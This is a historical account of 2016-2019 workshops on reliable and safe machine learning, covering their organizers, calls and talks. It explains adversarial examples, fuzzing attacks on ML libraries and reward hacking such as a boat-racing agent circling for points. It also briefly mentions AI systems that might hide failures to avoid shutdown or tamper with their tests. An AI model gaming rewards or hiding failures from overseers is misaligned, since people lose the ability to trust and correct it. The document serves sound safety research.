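# Conference workshops on reliable and safe machine learning, 2016 to 2019

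## What the workshops were and why reliability met safety there

Between 2016 and 2019 a small group of researchers organized one-day workshops on making machine learning reliable, secure and safe. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The workshops ran alongside the field's three large annual conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They attracted people who studied the failures of existing systems, such as speech recognizers that break down in a noisy room, and people who worried about losing control of far more capable future systems. In 2016 these two groups had few members in common and disagreed a good deal about what deserved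 attention.

### How a conference workshop works

A workshop is a day of talks, posters and discussion that volunteers run at a conference. For ICML 2016, the workshop chairs asked for proposals with a title, an abstract, the organizers' biographies, the invited speakers, a tentative timetable and a statement of whether funding was secured. Proposals were due on 12 February, and the chairs promised answers by 18 March. The organizers chose the speakers, moderated up to seven hours of sessions and maintained a website, while the conference handled registration.

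NIPS worked in much the same way. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops*, most workshop rooms held up to 300 people, and organizers could name four people a day for free registration. The conference did not pay for speakers' travel. It also ran symposia, which presented established themes to larger audiences, in rooms that held up to 1,300 people, or 4,500 in one case.

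Submitting to these workshops was easy. On ICLR's *SafeML2019* page, the organizers of the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop invited extended abstracts of up to four pages, let reviewers see the authors' names, and accepted work that was under review elsewhere. Successful authors presented a poster, and a few gave a talk. There would be "no formal published proceedings", only a list on the workshop's website. Review was quick for an ICML workshop on 11 August 2017, where authors could submit as late as 17 July and have a decision by the end of the month. The organizers of another workshop, in December 2019, warned in their *Call for Papers* that they would send only a yes or no, without comments, and they welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected. A workshop paper is therefore good evidence of what people were working on but weak evidence that the work was right.

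A conference workshop is cheap to start because the conference supplies the room and the audience. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, later gave ICLR $3,000 to support a workshop on security and safety in machine learning, and paid $3,500 for best-paper awards at another ICLR workshop. It gave $166,500 for a two-day alignment workshop that the nonprofit FAR AI ran itself ahead of NeurIPS 2023. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the grants may not have covered the full cost of each event.

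A workshop series can easily lapse because its organizers must apply again every year. In 2019, the NeurIPS workshop chairs told proposers that belonging to an existing series "neither helps nor hinders". The chairs picked only one of several strong proposals on similar topics, and they expected a returning series to bring in new organizers. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported 140 proposals for 2018 and 111 for 2019, when the chairs accepted 51. A rejected series has no journal or society to sustain it until the next year. Its records are also easily lost, since the programme often exists only on a website that one of the organizers has to maintain.

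### Five terms

*Robustness* means keeping up performance when inputs differ from the training data, whether by chance or because somebody wants the system to fail. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's junk mail is robust if it still catches spam after spammers notice what gets blocked and reword their messages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control, also used the example of spam filters on its page for the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, where it pointed out that a widely used filter changes the mail it will receive.

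*Distributional shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. A speech recognizer that learned from unaccented Americans in quiet rooms does badly on a Scottish caller in a train station. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called the training distribution p₀ and the distribution in use p*. They wanted a model to do well on p* often and to detect when it was doing badly. Some of them had seen speech systems produce wrong transcriptions with high confidence.

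One textbook fix is to weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that the examples most like the new data count more. This works if the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), is the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test that assumption without labels from the new setting, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. The weights also vary widely unless the two distributions are close.

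An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a photo app correctly files a picture x under "dog". Treat the picture as a long list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. An adversarial example is a second picture x′ that the app files under something else, although

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

The attacker changes no number in the picture by more than ε, a bound small enough that a person still sees the same dog. These tiny changes can add up, as they do in a simple model that scores a picture by a weighted sum of its numbers. If the attacker shifts each number by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A color picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 numbers, so if the weights average 0.01 in absolute value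 and ε is a hundredth of the brightness range, the score rises by about 15. The bound is part of the *threat model*, the statement of what an attacker knows and may change. It is convenient because researchers can measure it, but real attackers need not respect it. A spammer, for example, can rewrite a whole message.

*Reward hacking* is earning a high score on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. In a podcast discussion, Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Dario Amodei gave the example of a dishonest cleaner who knows that nobody will check and shoves the mess into a closet. The cleaner scores well because the only measure is whether the rooms look clean.

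*Value alignment* means making a system pursue what its users or society want, including what they never spelled out. A household robot asked to clear a desk, for example, should throw away a ticket for yesterday's concert but keep one for tomorrow's, without being told to. Taylor et al. (2016), writing for MIRI, noted that people who ask for a cure for Parkinson's disease do not want a plan that fills the planet with robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. They added that attempts to write "without doing anything drastic" into a formal objective tend to reward something unintended.

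### Montreal, December 2015

People at the time divided concerns about AI into short-term and long-term. In the glossary to its podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, placed short-term concerns within the next five to ten years. These included lost jobs, biased programs, and software that its makers cannot control after release. Long-term concerns involved more advanced systems, which might begin to appear in 10 to 30 years. The institute described the long-term concerns as mostly the same problems with worse consequences. Many researchers disagreed. Ariel Conn of the institute, who moderated the podcast, had watched the White House's 2016 symposia on AI and noticed speakers insisting that only short-term issues merited discussion, then discussing control and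 transparency, which matter in both the short and long term.

NIPS had hosted this debate in Montreal on 10 December 2015, at a six-hour symposium called "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning", organized by Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan. The *NIPS 2015* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists a panel on near-term issues, one on whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and an evening panel on what research to start now in case it did.

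Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had already compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Montreal he changed Mars to Alpha Centauri, according to Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan answered that complete uncertainty beyond five years also means you cannot rule out general AI within twenty. This reply is sound and removes Ng's reason for dismissing the question, but it gives no reason to think general AI is near.

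Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, doubted that machines would acquire the drives that make people harm each other, and saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety both overblown and underemphasized. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reported Legg's argument for starting early, which was that it is better to have answers before you need them. Ng was glad that others were studying such questions but did not want to spend his own time on them. Conn concluded that the panellists disagreed more about when to begin safety research than about whether to do it. That reading may be a little generous. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the symposium, and Victoria Krakovna, the other witness, helped to organize it.

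Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University sat on all three panels, and Percy Liang of Stanford gave a talk on how hard it is to write a specification for AI. Within months both had joined Weller in organizing the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop, at ICML in June 2016.

### Berkeley, May and June 2016

MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a longer event that spring, a 22-day colloquium at MIRI's offices that finished just before ICML. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, with about 15 attending on an average day, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The colloquium included 17 talks and four weekend workshops, on transparency, robustness and error-tolerance, preference specification, and situations with several interacting agents.

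The robustness week mixed the two kinds of worry more thoroughly than Montreal had. Its organizers wanted systems that "fail gracefully and detectably", and gave two reasons why this is hard. The first is statistical. The standard guarantees in learning theory, which bound a model's error on new data, hold only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old. The second, from the literature on long-term safety, is that a system that can plan may have an incentive to hide a failure if revealing it would get the system shut down. The talks ranged from Stefano Ermon of Stanford on methods of probabilistic inference with provable accuracy to Jim Babcock on how to test a general AI that might tamper with its own test environment.

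MIRI also recorded that the workshop on preference specification, the problem of stating or learning what people want, drew the most excitement.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared in June 2016 and gave reliability and safety researchers a common list of problems. It set aside superintelligence and focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design.

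"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision (reward hacking). It cannot ask the staff about every stray object, so it has to learn from a few questions what to throw out and what to keep (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping strategies, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). If it learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors, it could do damage by using them in an office (robustness to distributional shift). The paper traces side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective, and the oversight problem to a right objective that is impractical to check often. Exploration and distributional shift cause trouble even when the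 objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from the wrong data.

Amodei said the reception of his paper surprised him. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term AI worries, told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper offered something a researcher could sit down and write a paper on. He said the people who worried about the long term liked it too, although its examples were modest. Amodei was talking about his own work two months after it came out, but Etzioni's comment is harder to discount.

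### Why robustness looked like common ground

Amodei's reasoning also explains the organizers' hopes. He argued that any of the five problems, in a system more powerful than people, would lead to something like the scenarios that alarmed Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had set off much of the debate. Amodei disagreed with the long-term camp about tactics because he wanted problems that an experiment could test now.

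Robustness suited that plan especially well because it already had a literature, benchmarks and commercial users. It also covered problems on more than one timescale. A 2018 essay on the blog foldl.me, which sorted safety work into short-, mid- and long-term, classed the poisoning of training data as short-term and safe generalization to unfamiliar settings as mid-term. Steinhardt's call for the December 2016 workshop (*CfP*, 2016) mentioned self-driving cars and surgical assistants alongside the question of how a machine should act when it is unsure of its own values.

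Reliability and safety also shared a technical problem. When designers cannot write down what they want, they may train a model to judge it instead, and that model has adversarial examples like any other. An agent that seeks high scores is then searching for inputs on which the judge errs, as an attacker does with an image classifier. Amodei and colleagues made this connection in their discussion of reward hacking. It means that progress in defending classifiers could also make learned objectives harder to exploit.

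The workshops also had a social aim. CSER, the Cambridge centre that co-sponsored the December 2016 workshop, valued such meetings because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. Krakovna, who co-organized the 2019 workshop at ICLR, wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) that one of its main goals was to bring the near-term and long-term communities together. Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley researcher, later described the strategy more bluntly in the Alignment Newsletter, saying he would try to win people over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments about alignment.

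The 2016 paper puts robustness to distributional shift among the cases where the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. Much of the long-term worry is about a capable system with the wrong objective, and making that system robust only makes it better at pursuing the wrong thing. Robustness research addresses part of this problem when the objective is a learned judge, because the judge itself can be more or less robust. But it doesn't help if the designer trained the judge on the wrong question. Attendees at the Berkeley colloquium could choose between robustness and preferences, and they had put their energy into preferences.

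## Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild: the three editions of 2016 and 2017

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organized a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild three times, at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016 and at ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017. Researchers use "in the wild" to mean outside the laboratory, on data that nobody has cleaned or selected. Each edition started from nearly the same question, how anyone can know that a system that has worked well so far will keep working. The organizers' list of what might go wrong grew from three headings in New York to seven in Sydney. Two of the four new headings, on values and on reward hacking, were favourite topics of people who worried about the long term.

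### The organizers

Steinhardt's call for papers listed six organizers for the New York edition: Steinhardt and Percy Liang, who worked together at Stanford, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, Weller, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. MIRI's Berkeley colloquium had closed less than a week before the workshop. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) also lists Liang as an organizer of a workshop on non-convex optimization, held on the same day in a different hotel.

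Steinhardt, Liang and Weller stayed on as organizers for the Barcelona edition, joined by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Smitha Milli, also of Berkeley, organized the Sydney edition. Nobody from MIRI was on either committee. Nine people served over the three editions, and only Steinhardt and Weller served on all three committees.

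Steinhardt co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out the same month as the New York workshop. A year earlier, he had written an essay on the long-term and short-term challenges of making AI safe. On his Stanford home page, *Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt@cs)*, he named three aims for his research. He wanted systems that are provably secure against every attack a threat model allows, including attacks nobody has tried yet. He wanted "contracts" for models, meaning formal guarantees that hold across many input distributions, so that an engineer can rely on a model without knowing what data went into it. He also wanted algorithms that lower their confidence when they have had too little computing time to explore the alternatives. These aims overlap in large part with the workshop's headings on robustness, adaptation and awareness.

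### Sponsors and rules

Of the three calls, only the one for Barcelona lists sponsors. In it, Steinhardt thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, without saying how much each gave. The money probably went to travel, since NIPS did not pay for speakers' journeys. The New York and Sydney workshops may also have had funding that their calls did not mention. Steinhardt consulted part-time for Open Philanthropy during his doctorate.

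Authors had 26 days to respond to the New York call, which went out on 5 April 2016 with a deadline of 1 May, and seven weeks for the Barcelona call.

The Sydney call has the most complete rules. Steinhardt and his three co-organizers asked for papers of up to four pages, excluding references, in the conference's format. Review was not blind, so authors could put their names on their submissions. They could submit by 16 June and get an answer by 1 July, or submit by 17 July. The organizers said they wanted to accept late work while giving an early answer to people who had to arrange travel. After the decision, an author who used the later deadline had five days to finish the paper and eleven to reach Sydney. Four pages and two weeks of review suit a new idea or a first experiment better than a long proof or a large evaluation.

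### Three headings become seven

The table shows where each topic stood in the three calls.

| Topic | New York, June 2016 | Barcelona, December 2016 | Sydney, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | heading | heading | heading |
| Awareness of its own limits | one question, under robustness | heading | heading |
| Adaptation | heading | heading | heading |
| Monitoring | heading | heading | heading |
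| Values | part of a question, under adaptation | heading ("value learning") | heading ("value alignment") |
| Reward hacking | absent | absent | heading |
| Human factors | absent | absent | heading |

The organizers did most of the rewriting between the New York and Barcelona editions. For Sydney they kept the Barcelona questions word for word, renamed one heading and added two.

Under robustness, the New York organizers asked how a system can withstand unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and what to do when its training data depend on its own behaviour. For example, a video site may train its recommender on clicks, but people can click only on videos the recommender has shown them. The organizers added two topics for Barcelona: corrupted training data and misspecified models, whose assumed form does not match reality, such as a straight line fitted to curved data.

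Adaptation became slightly less ambitious. In New York the organizers mentioned cases with no overlap between the training data and the data in use, while in Barcelona they wrote "low overlap". The difference matters a lot for the textbook fix, which weights each training example x by p\*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose a driving system learns from 10,000 pictures, of which 1 percent show the road at night, and half of its driving will be at night. Each night picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each day picture a weight of about 0.5. The 100 night pictures now carry half of the total weight, and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 396. If there are no night pictures, weighting cannot help, because p₀(x) is zero for every night scene. The system can then learn about night driving only by assuming something about what day and night have in common, and the data cannot test that assumption.

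The topic of awareness developed from a single question at the New York workshop, about spotting bad inputs and acting cautiously on them. In Barcelona it covered whether a system can detect that its predictions are no longer reliable, that its surroundings have changed enough to require retraining, or that its confidence is poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct.

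Calibration matters because a system needs it to decide when to decline to answer. In its Sydney workshop book, ICML (2017) described another session that day, called Picky Learners, on systems that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for declining, the best rule is to answer only when the chance of error is below c. With c at 0.1, the system answers when it is more than 90 percent sure. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of that chance, and a model usually forms the estimate from the same training data that distributional shift has made obsolete. Declining to answer therefore works best on familiar inputs, where it is least needed. The organizers were right to separate awareness from robustness, because a system that fails at a task but detects the failure is far better than one that fails with high confidence.

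In New York the organizers asked how people could monitor a large system's performance for themselves and intervene meaningfully. By Barcelona they asked a less specific question about monitoring, which was how to tell whether a system is doing well and what tools help when it is not.

The standard of evidence also became looser. The New York organizers wanted methods that were principled or came with performance guarantees. In Barcelona they wanted approaches with "the potential to provide assurances of reliability". In Sydney they invited work on the challenges of applying machine learning reliably in the real world, and mentioned guarantees only to ask how human behaviour affects them. By then they also hoped to attract researchers from game theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science. Cognitive scientists rarely prove worst-case theorems, so the looser standard was probably connected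 to the broader audience.

#### Values

The organizers raised value alignment before Barcelona, in half a sentence under adaptation in the New York call, where they asked how an agent should act in a radically new setting when it is unsure of its loss function, the formula that scores its mistakes. The Barcelona organizers gave the idea its own heading and three questions: how to learn and balance everything people care about, how to act while unsure of the result, and how to make sure that a system reflects its users' values. They spoke of learning a "value function", by which they meant a description of what people want. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, that term usually means the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation.

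Uncertainty about what people value changes how a machine should act. Suppose a robot clearing a desk finds a concert ticket and assigns a 90 percent probability to its being rubbish. Throwing out rubbish is worth 1, and throwing out a ticket that the owner wants is worth −50, so throwing it out is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1 on average. If asking the owner reduces the value by 0.5, asking first is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so the robot should ask. A robot that was certain about its instructions would never ask. The hard part of value learning is getting numbers like the 50 from people who have never written them down.

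The heading on values arrived with Hadfield-Menell. At the main conference of the same NIPS, he and three colleagues presented a paper on value alignment, in which a person teaches a machine their reward function through instructive demonstrations. Victoria Krakovna highlighted the paper in her conference report for the Future of Life Institute. The workshop therefore dealt with values more openly after MIRI's two researchers had left the committee. By then people in a university robotics and AI group were working on the subject, and the workshop did not need an institute devoted to long-term risk to raise it.

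#### Reward hacking and human factors

The term reward hacking had become common after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The Sydney organizers asked how to make an objective immune to it and pointed readers to an example from OpenAI. In a boat-racing video game, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets as they reappeared, and it scored about 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. The game's scoring was not unusual, and rewarding only progress along the course could repair it. Immunity is a more demanding goal, because it would mean that no strategy, including those nobody has thought of, earns a high score for the wrong reason. This resembles Steinhardt's wish for security against all attacks, with the agent itself as the attacker.

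The organizers also added a heading on human factors. They observed that people adapt to the systems they use, and asked what happens to a guarantee if those people behave badly or work against the system. A car that is safe with an attentive driver may become unsafe if it drives so well for a month that the driver stops paying attention.

### What the conferences printed

Each conference also published a short abstract of the workshop in its programme. The abstracts are worded more cautiously than the calls for papers, at least from the Barcelona edition on.

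The New York abstract is an exception. ICML printed nearly the same opening as the call, leaving out little besides the mention of surgical assistants. The opening includes the aim of keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", a phrase missing from both later abstracts.

The abstract on NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* page lists four aspects, each briefly explained in brackets: robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring. It omits value learning, the fifth aspect in the call. The following summer's abstract, on ICML's page of the same name, lists three aspects and includes a sentence about human factors. It mentions neither value alignment nor reward hacking. The closest it comes is a remark about adapting to new "objectives", which a reader would probably take to mean a change of task.

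The Barcelona abstract may omit value learning because organizers write an abstract when they propose a workshop, often months before the call, and they may have thought of the topic later. That explanation works less well for Sydney. The organizers had already run an edition with a heading on values, and the Sydney call opens with the same three-aspect text as the official abstract before going on to seven lists of questions. Lack of space is also a weak explanation, since a few words in brackets would have been enough. The organizers may have regarded values as one example of reliability among many, or thought that a more conventional description would draw a larger crowd, but the documents do not establish the reason.

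The official programme presented a workshop on reliability engineering, while the call for papers sent by e-mail also invited papers on values. Some recipients of the call were still drawn by the engineering. Sébastien Destercke, a French computer scientist, forwarded the Sydney call to a mailing list for people who study imprecise probabilities, saying that the robustness aspects in particular might interest them. Krakovna, who read the Barcelona programme with long-term safety in mind, wrote that the workshop "also covered long-term problems", whereas a symposium on law and a workshop on interpretability kept to near-term issues.

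### New York and Sydney: what is left

The official records for New York and Sydney contain no speakers or papers. For New York, ICML listed only the organizers, the abstract and a room in the Marriott hotel on Times Square. For Sydney, its workshop book has the time (8:30 on a Friday morning), the room (C4.7) and the abstract. Weller helped organize a workshop on interpretability the day before, and the same book has a detailed timetable for it, with talk titles, summaries and the members of the closing panel. Several other Sydney workshops also have no timetable in the book, so the gap is not unusual. The organizers kept their own website for each edition, where authors would have looked for the programme.

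One Sydney paper is easy to trace because people who use its software cite it by the workshop's name. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen wrote it to introduce Foolbox, a Python package that makes adversarial examples and measures how well a model resists them. Researchers at the time often fixed the bound ε and reported how many pictures a model still got right. Results for different bounds are hard to compare. Rauber and his colleagues proposed to report the smallest change that fools the model:

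ε\*(x) = the smallest ε for which some x′ within ε of x gets a different label.

If a model scores a picture by a weighted sum and answers "dog" when the score is positive, the smallest change that flips that answer, ε\*, is exactly the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a picture with 150,528 numbers and weights that average 0.01 in absolute value, that sum is about 1,505. If the score is 30, ε\* is 30/1,505, or about 2 percent of the brightness range. The model passes a test at 1 percent and fails one at 3 percent, but ε\* does not depend on the size of change tested.

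Deep networks have no such formula, so Foolbox implements most of the attacks published by then and tunes each one to find the smallest change it can. This makes comparisons fairer, because results no longer depend on how carefully someone set up the attack. But an attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools a model. If the best known attack needs a change of 5 percent, a better one may need only 2 percent. Ruling out every attack below some size requires a proof, and Steinhardt was working on such proofs with Liang and others. Foolbox suited a workshop that had stopped insisting on guarantees. Other researchers used it widely in the following years, and its developers released a faster version in 2020.

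By the Sydney edition, several other workshops at the same conference covered parts of reliability. The day before, Li Erran Li and colleagues ran a workshop on self-driving cars that they expected to draw at least 200 people. Self-driving cars were also the standard example of a high-stakes application for the organizers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. One speaker at the cars workshop, Amar Shah of Cambridge, argued that a car's knowledge of its own uncertainty matters as much as its accuracy, a point that belongs under the awareness heading. On Friday, the day of the reliability workshop, others on privacy and security, on learners that may decline to answer, and on people working alongside machine learning systems met on the same floor, so researchers interested in those topics had a more specialized place to go. No workshop in Sydney had value alignment or reward hacking in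 its title, so Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild had the least competition on those topics, but its printed abstract did not mention them.

The Barcelona edition is much better documented. CSER, one of the sponsors, counted 29 papers at the workshop and described them all as work on AI safety. That description is generous, because the organizers had invited papers on reliability in general.

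## What was presented at the Barcelona edition in December 2016

The Barcelona workshop met in Room 113 on Friday 9 December 2016, one of 28 NIPS workshops that opened that day. The timetable in the workshop book (NIPS, 2016) lists seven half-hour talks, five quarter-hour talks, three rounds of brief poster announcements, a poster session and a closing panel on what makes machine learning hard to rely on in practice. NIPS generated the book two days before the workshop and warned that organizers make last-minute changes, so some of the listed speakers may not have presented.

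| Start | Speaker | Talk | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Martin Zinkevich | Rules for Reliable Machine Learning | production |
| 9:30 | D. Sculley | What's your ML Test Score? | production |
| 10:30 | Yishay Mansour | Robust Learning and Inference | corruption and shift |
| 11:00 | Jennifer Hill | Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference | corruption and shift |
| 11:30 | Anqi Liu | Robust Covariate Shift Classification Using Multiple Feature Views | corruption and shift |
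| 1:15 | Doug Tygar | (no title) | attackers |
| 1:45 | Ian Goodfellow | Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training | attackers |
| 2:15 | Octavian Suciu | Summoning Demons | attackers |
| 3:30 | Anca Dragan | Learning Reliable Objectives | objectives |
| 4:00 | Mykel Kochenderfer | The AI behind a new aircraft collision avoidance system | control |
| 4:30 | Okke Schrijvers | Online Prediction with Selfish Experts | incentives |
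| 4:45 | D. Sculley | TensorFlow Debugger | production |

Talks on attackers took 75 minutes in total, as did talks on statistics, and talks on production engineering took an hour. Value learning was a heading in Steinhardt's call for papers, but only Dragan's talk had a title about what a system should aim for, and it took about a tenth of the speaking time.

### Production engineering

Google engineers opened the day. Zinkevich (2016) presented *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning*, which gives advice on building models for real products. Colleagues at Google later cited it on questions such as how quickly a model goes out of date. Sculley then presented *What's your ML test score?*, a checklist for teams about to launch a model in a product. Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), including Sculley, published the full version as *The ML Test Score*, which lists 28 tests, seven each for data,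 models, infrastructure and monitoring.

Most of the tests are simple. A team should write down what it expects of its data, for instance that an adult is between one and ten feet tall, and check new data against those expectations. It should measure quality separately for each important group of users, because overall accuracy can rise by 1 percent while accuracy in one country falls by half. It should try a new model on a small share of traffic before using it for all of it.

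A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Breck and colleagues add up the points in each group and take the lowest of the four totals as the score. A team that automates all 21 tests on data, models and infrastructure but runs only two monitoring tests, both by hand, has totals of 7, 7, 7 and 1. It therefore scores 1, which puts it in the band where serious holes in reliability are possible. A score between 3 and 5 suits a mission-critical system. Taking the minimum stops a team from making up for a neglected area with extra work on another, but Breck and colleagues admitted that it also hides much of what an individual engineer contributes.

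They interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no single test was in place at more than 80 percent of them. The test they thought perhaps most important, which checks for skew between training and use, was among the least common. Skew arises when one program computes an input during training and another computes it in the live product. If the training program counts a customer's purchases over 30 days and the live program counts them over 28, the model receives subtly wrong numbers and nothing crashes. One team had no way to notice if its worldwide service was failing in a single country. A speech team was sure its system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team paused for a long time, then agreed it had not considered this.

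There is less evidence for the score than for the individual tests. Breck and colleagues said the bands matched their impressions of Google's systems, but they gave no failure rates, so a reader cannot tell whether a team that scores 4 has fewer breakdowns than a team that scores 2. The tests do offer an easy defence against distributional shift. An engineer who logs live inputs and compares them with the training data will notice when the inputs change, but not when the correct answers change. Sculley's second talk was on the TensorFlow Debugger, which lets an engineer follow a model's calculation step by step on a single example, as another of the 28 tests requires.

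### Attackers and bugs

Doug Tygar of Berkeley had helped write a 2010 classification of attacks on learning systems. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) summarized it as distinguishing integrity attacks, which get hostile input past the system, from availability attacks, which make the system reject harmless input. Goodfellow, who would argue a year later that adversarial robustness matters for alignment, spoke next. The title of his talk named both adversarial examples and their main defence, adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly.

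Suciu, a member of the University of Maryland team behind *Summoning Demons*, then spoke about attacks that don't depend on a weakness in the learning method. Stevens and colleagues looked for ordinary programming errors in the software, which earlier research had assumed worked as intended. They considered an attacker who can read the source code and supply some of the inputs but cannot stop other people from supplying theirs. Such access is realistic because much learning software is open source, and a program that sorts malware receives files from malicious people by design.

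Stevens and colleagues adapted fuzzing, a standard method in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. A learning program with a bug may return a wrong answer without crashing, so they modified the programs to crash whenever the answer changed from right to wrong. An ordinary fuzzing tool would then search for wrong answers too. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV, a popular image library, had found a face. After about 10 million alterations, the tool produced a file that other software displayed as a recognizable face but OpenCV drew incorrectly, so its detector found no face. Adversarial examples usually exploit what a particular model has learned, but this picture would get past any model that depends on the faulty drawing code.

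One group of researchers found seven bugs in four open-source packages and exploited six of them. The most worrying kind let an attacker corrupt the program's memory and so alter data that other people had submitted. The attacker could then hide a malicious file by disrupting how the system grouped harmless ones, which is impossible for an attacker who can only choose his own inputs.

Three of the bugs let an attacker run code or shut the program down, and these received official vulnerability numbers. The bugs that only caused wrong predictions received none, and the software's maintainers marked many of them as problems they would not fix. Stevens and colleagues concluded that people misunderstood the threat. Maintainers of a numerical library could reply that they never promised correct results on hostile input, and the researchers said it was unclear who should fix some of the bugs.

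Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, a simple check with another image library let through only 7, or 0.2 percent (the paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.0022 percent). The altered face would have passed the check, however, because it was a valid image file.

### Predicting from corrupted data

Mansour, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, supplied the only abstract in the workshop's printed programme. *Robust Learning and Inference* treated prediction as a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. An adversary picks a rule for corrupting the observations from a finite list that the predictor knows, and the predictor tries to guess the truth from the corrupted observations.

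Suppose a machine is equally likely to be working or broken. Sensors A and B each report its state correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, and an adversary may overwrite A. A predictor who trusts A can be wrong 90 percent of the time, because the adversary can reverse every reading. A predictor who trusts only B is wrong 10 percent of the time whatever the adversary does. No strategy guarantees a lower error rate, because the adversary can replace A's readings with coin tosses, which leaves only B's readings as evidence. The value of the game, meaning the lowest error rate the predictor can guarantee, is therefore 10 percent.

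In this example the guarantee doesn't reduce accuracy. Even without an adversary, two equally good sensors do no better than one, since the predictor can only guess when they disagree. If A were right 99 percent of the time, ignoring it would raise the error rate from 1 percent to 10 percent when nobody was attacking. A designer has to decide whether an attack is likely enough to justify the extra errors.

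It also matters when the adversary chooses. Mansour studied one version in which the adversary picks a rule in advance and another in which he sees the true readings first. If the predictor adds a third 90 percent sensor, C, and takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time without interference. If the adversary can reverse any one of the three sensors but must choose it before seeing the readings, the vote is wrong 17.2 percent of the time. If he can look first, it is wrong 27.1 percent of the time, because a single sensor error is enough for him to reverse a correct reading and make the majority wrong.

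Small games can be solved by hand, but 30 yes-or-no observations already allow more than a billion inputs. Mansour described the main result of *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, a method that computes a near-optimal strategy given any program that makes predictions without an adversary. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of observations and rules. He developed the method with Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz.

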